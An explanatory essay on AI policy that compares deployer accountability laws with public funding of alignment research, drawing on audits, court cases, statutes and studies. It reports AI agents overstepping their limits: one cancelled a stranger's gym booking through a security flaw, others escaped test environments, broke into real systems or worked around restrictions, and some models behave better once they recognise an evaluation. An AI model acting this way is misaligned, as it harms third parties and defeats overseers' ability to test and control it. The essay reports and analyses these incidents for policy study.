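# Dividing AI policy effort between deployer accountability and technical alignment research

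## Developers, deployers and users, and the four places policy can put its effort

AI policy is the work that governments, regulators and public funders do to gain the benefits of artificial intelligence and limit its harms. Usually, one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a third puts the product to use. A failure at any of these stages can hurt members of the public. Governments have limited money, staff and parliamentary time, so they have to decide which stages to focus on most. Much of the debate is about whether to prioritise accountability for the organisations that use AI, meaning a duty to explain their conduct to someone who can impose consequences, or research on making models behave as intended. Preventing deliberate abuse and teaching people what AI systems cannot do compete for the same resources.

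### From the model to the patient

Software that writes up medical appointments involves developers, deployers and users. A doctor switches the tool on, talks with a patient, and gets a draft note for the record. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes how a company might build such a tool. It would probably start from a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude, which is trained for many tasks and which others can adapt to particular ones. The developer trains the model, and its safety work consists of choices about training, general testing, safeguards and documentation. A medical software company then adapts the model for clinics, and its safety work includes validating the product in clinical conditions and monitoring its errors. Neither company can easily do the other's work, because the developer cannot foresee every clinical use and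 the software company has trouble finding weaknesses inherited from the model.

A hospital or a family practice then buys the tool. It is the deployer, an organisation that puts an AI system to use under its own authority. The doctor who runs the tool and relies on the note is the user. The patient is an affected person, someone the output affects whether or not they use the system. Developers are upstream in this chain, and deployers and users are downstream. Patients mostly have to trust all three, and few would know to ask whether the notes are being checked. CP24 (2026) reported that Ontario's auditor general, whose office had examined these tools, noticed her own doctor using one and asked the practice to make sure it was checking the notes.

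The European Union's AI Act writes most of these roles into law, under slightly different names. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market, so the model's developer and the medical software company are both providers, and the second is a "downstream provider". "Deployer" means much the same as in ordinary usage. It includes a doctor who runs a practice alone, who is then both deployer and user, but excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Roles depend on what an organisation does, so one organisation can hold several. A hospital that has a notes tool built for it and puts the tool into service under its own name is a provider as well as a deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps the Act's six main categories of actor, covers movement between roles as a separate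 topic. American writing uses the terms more loosely. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* treats a company that "customized and deployed" an agent as a single party, so the medical software company may be called a provider in one text and a deployer in another.

A developer can use its own model to work on its own code or research, before releasing it or without ever doing so. In this arrangement, called internal deployment, one company is both developer and deployer, and its staff are the users. There is no outside customer, such as a hospital or bank, to notice a fault and refuse the product. EU law covers some internal deployment, since putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", and a downstream provider can be a company building on its own model. But Article 2 of the Act, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope,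 definitions, AI literacy*, exempts research, testing and development that come before a model goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A laboratory trial of an unreleased model therefore falls outside the Act, while using the same model for the company's daily work arguably falls inside it, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two apart.

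### Four emphases and the failures they target

Policy that focuses on deployer responsibilities targets careless deployment by requiring hospitals, banks and airlines to choose AI systems with care, test them and supervise their use. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives a clear example. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers from which health-care providers could buy AI note-taking tools. Accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a bidder's possible score, while a domestic presence in Ontario made up 30%. A bidder could score zero on accuracy and still qualify. In tests on simulated appointments, 12 of the 20 tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The evaluators documented these errors, but Supply Ontario still approved the suppliers.

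If a doctor signs one of those notes without reading it, that is overreliance, which the emphasis on user understanding is meant to prevent. The underlying habit is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. Physicians objected to the Ontario audit because doctors are expected to review each note. That is true, but it makes the tool's safety depend on a check that automation bias can lead doctors to skip. Ontario's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. A wrong drug in a record can therefore count as careless deployment or as overreliance, depending on whether one looks at the deployer's lapse or the doctor's.

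Misuse is different because the user intends the harm. iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a single attacker who broke into scores of sites and whose targets included online shops in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. Training that user to use AI better would only have increased the harm. Misuse prevention tries to keep dangerous abilities away from such people, or to make models refuse their requests.

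Technical alignment research, the last of the four, studies how to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. It targets misalignment, in which a model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended and that no one directed it to pursue. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) recounts an example in which OpenAI's agents got out of the company's test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

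Other writers divide the field differently, and the divisions affect the conclusions. Google DeepMind's strategy paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), groups harms by the remedy that works on them. It separates misalignment from plain mistakes, such as a misheard drug name, because ordinary safety engineering already handles mistakes fairly well. It treats severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and concentrates on those two. It also has a class of structural risks, which often each need their own remedy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, uses three headings, which Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* lists as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" covers both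 systems that fail and systems that act outside their intended limits, so a funder cannot tell from a count of malfunctions how many alignment research might have prevented.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to sorting harms by component at all. It argues that harm arises from how models, organisations and people interact, and that even a well-run evaluation of a model will not prevent it alone. The essay compares this to Hurricane Katrina, after which governments responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood-control system, though weakened public services had also helped turn the flood into a disaster. It recommends that policy address data sets, organisational routines and professional training as well as models. Supporters of starting with the model reply that a fix made at training or release reaches every product built on the model, whereas nobody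 can visit every clinic. Both sides can be right about different failures, since a better model would not have changed Ontario's scoring sheet, nor would a better scoring sheet stop agents from escaping a developer's own tests.

### What policy weight consists of

Policy weight is the share of public money, legal duties, regulator staff and political attention that one approach receives. These four things do not convert into one another at a fixed rate, so a claim such as "governments should put half their effort into alignment" means little until someone specifies which of the four they mean.

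A law that requires hospitals to test AI tools before using them costs the treasury little beyond drafting and enforcement, because the hospitals do the testing. Where the state funds the hospitals, it still pays for some of that testing indirectly. Ontario's health ministry, for example, partly funds the note-taking programme. A research grant, by contrast, costs public money from the first day and binds no one, since developers remain free to ignore the findings.

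Duties also need people with the time and instructions to enforce them. Ontario's bidding process called for threat and privacy assessments, but the province's Auditor General found that five of the 20 approved suppliers had submitted none. Eleven had sent no outside audit or certification of their security. The agency relied mainly on the suppliers' own declarations. Spending can also fail when no duty accompanies it. The province built a course on responsible use of AI but left it optional, and by August 2025 about 3% of its public servants (1,800 of 55,000) had taken it.

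Political attention is the hardest of the four to measure, and it can undo the others. The EU had already enacted broad duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems when it passed an amending package, the Digital Omnibus, that delayed them. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for one large group of these systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for others apply from 2028. In the same package, lawmakers added a narrow measure against misuse that bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse.

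Some of these choices compete for money. A grant for alignment research and a public course on AI draw on the same budget, while a hospital's duty to check its notes takes nothing directly from the research fund. However, Fast Company Middle East warns that developers may do less once the law makes someone downstream do more. Approaches can also work against each other in their effects. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a well-aligned future AI agent with general abilities creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because it would also faithfully do what malicious people want. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk, but argue that alignment need not do so in principle. The conflict therefore matters more for which alignment research a funder picks than for whether to fund any.

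### One fitness class, four remedies

In April 2026 a man in Melbourne asked an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, to book his gym classes. By his account, the agent found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve places months further ahead than the rules allowed. He then asked whether it could move him up the waitlist for a full class. It cancelled another customer's place, which moved him from fourth to third, and could not restore it when he asked. The harm was small, and the evidence is thin in places. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that he works for a company selling AI products, which made many readers suspicious. Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, adds that he declined an interview and had deleted his blog post about the incident. The hack is therefore best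 treated as alleged, but the case is still useful because it does not fit neatly into any of the four emphases.

Duties on deployers would have changed almost nothing, because no organisation between Anthropic and the user deployed the agent. The agent software, OpenClaw, is free and runs on the user's own machine. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes how the user chooses the model that drives it, and this user chose Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Sigmalive. The EU's AI Act would exempt him as a private individual. If a concierge firm had run the same agent for its clients, the law could have required an employee to approve any step that affected someone else's booking.

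The Melbourne user might have acted differently if he had understood the software better, but he was no novice. Warnings had also been published. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) had reported in February that the same program sent a software engineer and his wife more than 500 messages after he gave it access to his messages. The Melbourne user also had a direct warning, because the agent had already broken the booking limit before he raised the waitlist. He seems not to have expected that asking the agent whether something was possible would lead it to do it. His general knowledge of AI evidently had not taught him this, but a course could.

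A common safeguard against misuse is to train models to refuse to break into systems, whoever is asking, and such a refusal would have stopped this agent. A check for malicious customers would have let the agent's user through, because he says he never meant to remove anyone, although moving up a queue does mean passing somebody. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually do reject such behaviour. Money spent on that kind of refusal serves both misuse prevention and alignment, so any split between the two budgets would be a guess.

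Alignment research had the most to offer here. The user wanted a booking, and the agent took that goal literally and removed another customer to achieve it. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, called the case a "textbook alignment failure". A model that understood, as any receptionist would, that the user wanted to get in by the ordinary rules would have reported that the class was full. That improvement would have reached every user of the model, including those whom courses and inspectors miss.

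It would not have fixed the gym's software. Shafiabady said the "real risk" was in the fragile system that the agent exploited, and any person or program that found the flaw could have exploited it too, including agents running on models whose makers had done no alignment work. The customer who lost a place had not used AI or agreed to anything. An ordinary duty on the booking company to secure its product would have protected that customer from anyone trying to exploit the flaw, but that duty belongs to computer security law, outside all four emphases. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* lists the user, OpenClaw's developers, the model company and the gym as candidates for compensating the customer, and finds little settled law for choosing between them.

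## The case for holding deployers responsible

Deployers such as banks, hospitals and airlines are easy to identify and locate, and they usually have a regulator, which makes them an obvious place for policy to start. The case for concentrating on them rests on four premises: the harm an AI system does depends on the setting in which people use it; the deployer controls that setting; existing law can reach the deployer; and organisations change their conduct when they face sanctions. If all four hold, a government can reduce harm this year, without waiting for researchers to make models reliable.

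### Harm depends on the setting

Safety engineers usually assess a machine for the conditions in which it will run, such as the particular roads, speed limits and weather a self-driving car will face. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with safety work on the largest AI models, which mostly concerns traits that matter in any setting, such as whether a model could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb.

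In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are limits to what work on models alone can achieve. They used phishing as an example. An email that urges an employee to open an attachment before a deadline looks like any other office email. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model drafting the email never receives. A developer therefore couldn't prevent its model from writing phishing emails without also preventing it from writing ordinary ones.

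Narayanan and Kapoor see the same difficulty with biological weapons, because most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work. With disinformation, a propagandist could use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by taking its accurate summary of a news story and adding the misleading frame separately. They would put most defences where attacks land, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also want companies that host models to look for abusive accounts, because hundreds of queries from one account give an analyst much more evidence of its owner's purpose than a single request does.

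This gives deployer accountability less support than it first appears to. The essay is mainly about misuse, and the defenders it discusses are often the targets of an attack, such as a company filtering its own mail, rather than organisations that chose to deploy AI. It excludes overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, and says that studying models makes sense there. It also allows exceptions within misuse, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of how it is used. For hospitals and banks, the essay supports only the narrower claim that nobody can answer a safety question properly without first specifying a context.

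Narayanan and Kapoor extended that claim to AI in general in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, slowly and through ordinary institutions. They hold developers and deployers mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and want regulation to fill the gaps that market incentives leave. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the hospital software company Epic. It did well in the company's own validation, but an outside study of hospital patients found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after somebody had spotted the infection. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products", and warns that evaluating a model does not establish whether a product is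 useful. A hospital can find that out by testing the product on its own patients.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting. Choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that exclude one or the other do not help. O'Keefe has the stronger argument about the claim in the AI Snake Oil essay's title, because the essay's own exceptions concede the point. The essay goes further in a footnote, accepting that many developers reasonably make their models refuse all nude images, although the models cannot tell whether the person depicted has consented.

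The spread of AI agents has also weakened the phishing argument. A model that drafts an email in one exchange has little context, but an agent that reads files, browses websites and operates accounts has much more. The agent in the Melbourne gym case had access to the waitlist and to the booking it cancelled, so it had enough information to tell that another customer would lose out. The setting still matters for agents, but a lack of context is no longer a general reason to look for safeguards outside the model.

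### What the deployer controls

A deployer chooses the product, the tasks it performs, the people who check its output and the procedure for complaints. A developer can advise on these choices but cannot make them. Utah's acne-prescription pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, shows how such choices can protect patients. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

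The staged review is a reasonable test for common errors but a weak one for rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 100, reviewing the first 100 patients would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If the rate were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 10% after 100 patients and 39% after 500. These figures assume that the physician catches every mistake. The short list of treatments probably does more to protect patients from rare errors, since a wrongly chosen acne cream seldom does lasting damage, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for blood thinners.

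A deployer's ability to prevent harm is a good reason to give it a duty to do so, but the duty alone does not give it the necessary expertise. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) compares a multinational that has in-house lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that buys an off-the-shelf tool. Both fall into the same risk class under the EU's AI Act, although only the multinational is likely to notice when the tool goes wrong. Terren objects that the Act requires records and human oversight from deployers regardless of whether they have the staff, incentives and safeguards to use the system responsibly. The Ontario audit supports this point, since the province's purchasing agency controlled the choice of note-taking tools and used that control badly.

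### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

A small, well-known case supports the third premise, that existing law can reach deployers. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. The airline's page on bereavement fares, which the chatbot linked to, ruled out refunds for completed travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

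In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". The member held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

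The case fits the argument for deployer responsibility very well, although the decision does not bind other courts and the sum was trivial for an airline. No developer could have known Air Canada's refund policy, while the airline could have caught the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own web page. The tribunal also did not need an AI statute or an understanding of how the chatbot worked. It ruled against Air Canada even though the airline gave it no information about the chatbot's workings.

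The error in Moffatt's case was easy to prove because it was in plain text and Moffatt had a screenshot. A job applicant whom an algorithm ranks 400th out of 500 gets no such evidence and may never learn that software was involved. Legislators in Europe and Colorado wrote special duties for deployers largely to deal with such decisions.

### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The Act's main duties for deployers apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. According to National Law Review's summary, those uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An airline's customer-service chatbot is not on the list.

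Article 26 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*) sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system must do. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system while it runs and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that even proper use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

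Much of this depends on the provider's instructions, which set the standard for both use and monitoring. A hospital that faithfully follows poor instructions meets the article's first requirement, although it must still stop using the system if it sees danger. The article also lets deployers organise their own oversight, which suits a large bank better than a small clinic.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no such duty. Parliament wanted it to apply to nearly all deployers of high-risk systems, but the final text narrowed it. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness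 or to price life and health insurance. It exempts critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do the assessment.

The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the duty's roots and sets out the elements of a model template. A purchaser who answered the assessment's questions honestly would have had trouble approving some of Ontario's note-taking tools.

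None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, delayed Articles 26 and 27 until December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It left the text of Article 26 unchanged but eased Article 27 slightly. A deployer may now reuse parts of the data protection assessment it has already done, and the EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire.

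A less noticed clause may matter more than the delay. A system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly, and later copies of the same type and model count as the old system. A bank could buy a credit-scoring product launched in November 2027 and use it for years without having to keep Article 26 logs or carry out an Article 27 assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule spares companies the cost of redesigning working products, but it also gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

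### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed what supporters billed as the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It required deployers to guard against algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. According to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026), the state replaced it in response to complaints from industry and the federal government. The new law drops many of the old procedural duties, including the impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

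The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the Colorado AI Act, on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it. The law covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To count as a material influence, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

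A deployer must give notice before using such software on someone. If the decision goes against that person, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct false personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The deployer must keep records for three years. If somebody sues for discrimination under existing law, the court divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The statute also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

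The law defines human review unusually well. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". These requirements come close to banning automation bias. However, the act exempts most decisions by health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, though not their employment decisions. It also treats insurers that comply with an existing state insurance rule as compliant with the act. A Colorado hospital that used AI to prioritise patients for treatment would mostly owe them a general notice that it uses advanced technology.

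In December 2026, deployers in both Europe and the United States can be held responsible mostly under ordinary laws on negligence, discrimination, consumer protection and data protection. Legislators have postponed the European AI-specific duties and rewritten the American ones before anyone had to obey them, which weakens the claim, sometimes made by advocates of deployer accountability, that such duties are a quicker option than research.

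### Whether organisations respond to sanctions

Companies react to large and likely penalties. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Agent Liability EU notes. Smaller firms face the lower of the two. The Act does not list Article 27 among the breaches that carry this maximum, so the penalty for skipping the assessment that Article 27 requires depends largely on national rules.

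Deployer laws tend to fail because violations are unlikely to be caught. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, but the law leaves much of that judgement to the employer, so outsiders can't tell which ones broke the law. New York State's comptroller later audited the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

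Colorado may repeat this experience. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation, so a lender with thousands of applicants could face a large total. But only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the Colorado General Assembly gave the department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week, to oversee the state's lenders, landlords, employers and schools. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give first offenders 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing. A company that had simply neglected the law could therefore avoid any penalty by complying within 60 days of being notified.

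The reply is that this is an argument for paying for more inspectors, who cost little compared with most things governments buy. That is a fair reply, and private claims can also hold some deployers responsible, as Moffatt's did. Colorado's act creates no new right to sue but preserves existing ones. But a legislature that passes a deployer law, even a long one, and funds only two-fifths of a person to enforce it has put very little policy effort into deployer accountability.

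### Whether the deployer can explain the decision

Piernot and Jankov (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that the organisation legally required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A credit refusal may involve a bank's own rules, a vendor's software, a cloud service and another company's general-purpose model. The bank's logs usually show what it sent to the AI service and what came back, but they often omit the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the threshold for refusal and any changes other software then made to the answer. Companies also replace hosted models, so a system that a bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

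Deployers also often lack evidence of their own conduct. In a guide for smaller firms, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies asked to prove human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart. They need the name of the reviewer, the limits of their authority, the events that trigger a review and a record of what happened. Most mid-sized companies have a data retention policy, but many cannot show that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

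One option is to rule against any deployer that cannot explain a decision. Air Canada did not describe its chatbot, and the tribunal still ruled against it. A few such losses would give banks a strong reason to refuse products that come without proper records. This works for large buyers, but a family doctor or a small landlord has little power to negotiate with a software company, let alone with the developer of the underlying model, and might avoid useful tools altogether because of the risk.

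The other answer is to make developers hand over the information, which is separate from making them pay for harm. Colorado's act requires developers to give deployers a statement of intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also give notice of material updates, which addresses the case of the model that changes between spring and autumn. But a deployer must pass on details of the software and the data only to the extent that it receives them from the developer. A developer that withholds something as a trade secret has to say so, but the rejected applicant may still not get an explanation.

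The EU's approach relies more on the company between the model and the deployer. Under the amended Article 25, a firm that turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one can demand documentation, information about known failure modes, and technical access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be made high-risk, so a line in the terms of use may be enough to avoid these obligations. A separate paragraph still requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, including suppliers of general-purpose models, on the information needed to comply.

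Mandatory logging also helps if the logs contain the right information and are kept long enough. The EU minimum of six months is short for someone who learns of a decision late and then has to find a lawyer. Colorado's three years is much better, though the act says only that the records "may include" version identifiers. Both legislatures could easily fix this by requiring deployers to keep, for each contested type of decision, the model version, prompt and settings that produced the output. Without those records, even honest experts might be unable to establish how a refusal came about.

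### Whether the human overseer catches the error

Both laws rely heavily on a person to check the machine. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green also argues that oversight rules can make matters worse by making a faulty system seem legitimate and by shifting blame from the vendor and the agency's leaders to the front-line worker who failed to overrule the system.

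More recent experiments support the first part of this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half. The study was small and no patient was at risk, but the participants were trained professionals of the kind Article 26 describes.

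In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without help from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or had one without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might resist the AI's preferences more but also screen more applications in less time.

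The result was much better in breast-cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women, AI software scored the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist then read most of the scans and two read the riskiest, whereas standard practice uses two for every scan. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 under standard practice. This met the trial's criterion that AI-supported screening be no worse than standard practice.

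The results probably differ because the humans had different tasks. The Swedish radiologists examined every image themselves and used the software to decide where to look hardest. The doctors in Pakistan received a written answer and had to find the fault in it, as an Ontario doctor must when signing an AI-drafted note. The experiments weaken the case for oversight rules but leave the case for deployer responsibility largely intact, because the deployer decides how the work is arranged. For example, a hospital can have the doctor record the prescription before seeing the draft note, a step no developer can impose on it.

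Green would therefore require a public agency to justify using an algorithm before it does so, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to reject the plan. Private deployers could meet a similar test without much expense. A hospital could slip notes with known errors into a doctor's queue, count how many the doctor catches, and change the procedure if the doctor misses too many. Article 26 and Colorado's act both call for trained reviewers, but neither requires a deployer to measure whether those reviewers catch errors. Utah could add such a test to its pilot, where physicians will already be checking prescriptions every week.

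## The case for technical alignment research

A hospital that tests its doctors with planted errors will probably catch more wrong prescriptions, but it cannot change the model that writes the notes. People who would put alignment research first argue that some serious harm comes from tendencies a model acquires in training, which deployers cannot remove or reliably detect. They add that developers spend too little on the problem because much of the benefit goes to rivals and the public, and that outside funding can produce progress. The case for public funding depends most on the last two claims, because a government could accept the rest and still spend nothing if companies already did enough or money made no difference.

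### What alignment researchers do

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Its developer then trains it on example conversations and uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers. Alignment researchers try to influence what the model learns at each stage. They may add documents that describe how an AI should behave, write better example answers, or change which answers earn a reward.

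Researchers then audit the model. In a "honeypot" test, they put it in an invented situation where misbehaving would help it reach its goal, and count how often it misbehaves. Petri, an open-source tool, automates a broader version in which one AI invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns, and a judge model scores the tested model's worst behaviour. Researchers also check whether audits work by training models to have a hidden goal and asking other people to discover it.

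A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the work of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked 0% misaligned in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Interpretability research addresses this problem by examining a model's internal computations as well as its answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that without understanding how models work internally, developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out.

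Interpretability teams have narrowed their aims. Google DeepMind's team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year and now does more work on catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes, according to Jack Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Some new tools describe a model's internal activity in words. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a round-up of recent papers, one such tool is good enough for audits before release, provided that auditors confirm its suggestions by other means. Funders can judge progress on these narrower aims more easily, because researchers can test whether a tool finds a planted fault.

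### Harm that starts in the model

Several incidents in 2026 support the first claim. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

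Sceptics can fairly answer that people created the conditions for these failures. In the first four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The models had a hacking task and ran without their usual cyber safeguards. A correct network setting would have prevented all four failures without any advance in alignment.

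That explanation fits the British case less well, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model still went outside its task. It fits Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) even less well, since that report includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. But Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, so this evidence provides little support for the word "serious" in the first claim.

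Many supporters of technical alignment research are mainly worried about later models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) described most current models as "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. A tendency to get around restrictions would do more damage in an agent that ran a company's payments for a week. This forecast is reasonable, but a government that funds alignment research because of it is paying to guard against a harm that has so far appeared mostly in small forms.

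### What a deployer can see and change

Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users have no access to a developer's training data, evaluation procedures or monitoring, so they cannot check for themselves that a system serves their interests. A bank that rents a model over the internet is in much the same position. It can read what the model writes, including any written reasoning the developer makes available, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

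A deployer may be able to contain a model without understanding it. A hospital can let a notes tool draft text without letting it send prescriptions. This is good practice and works well for narrow tasks, but it works less well for agents, which are useful because they act on someone's behalf. The Melbourne gym agent, for example, could not have done its job without access to the booking system. Limiting access also doesn't change how the model tends to behave, so every deployer has to set the limits correctly.

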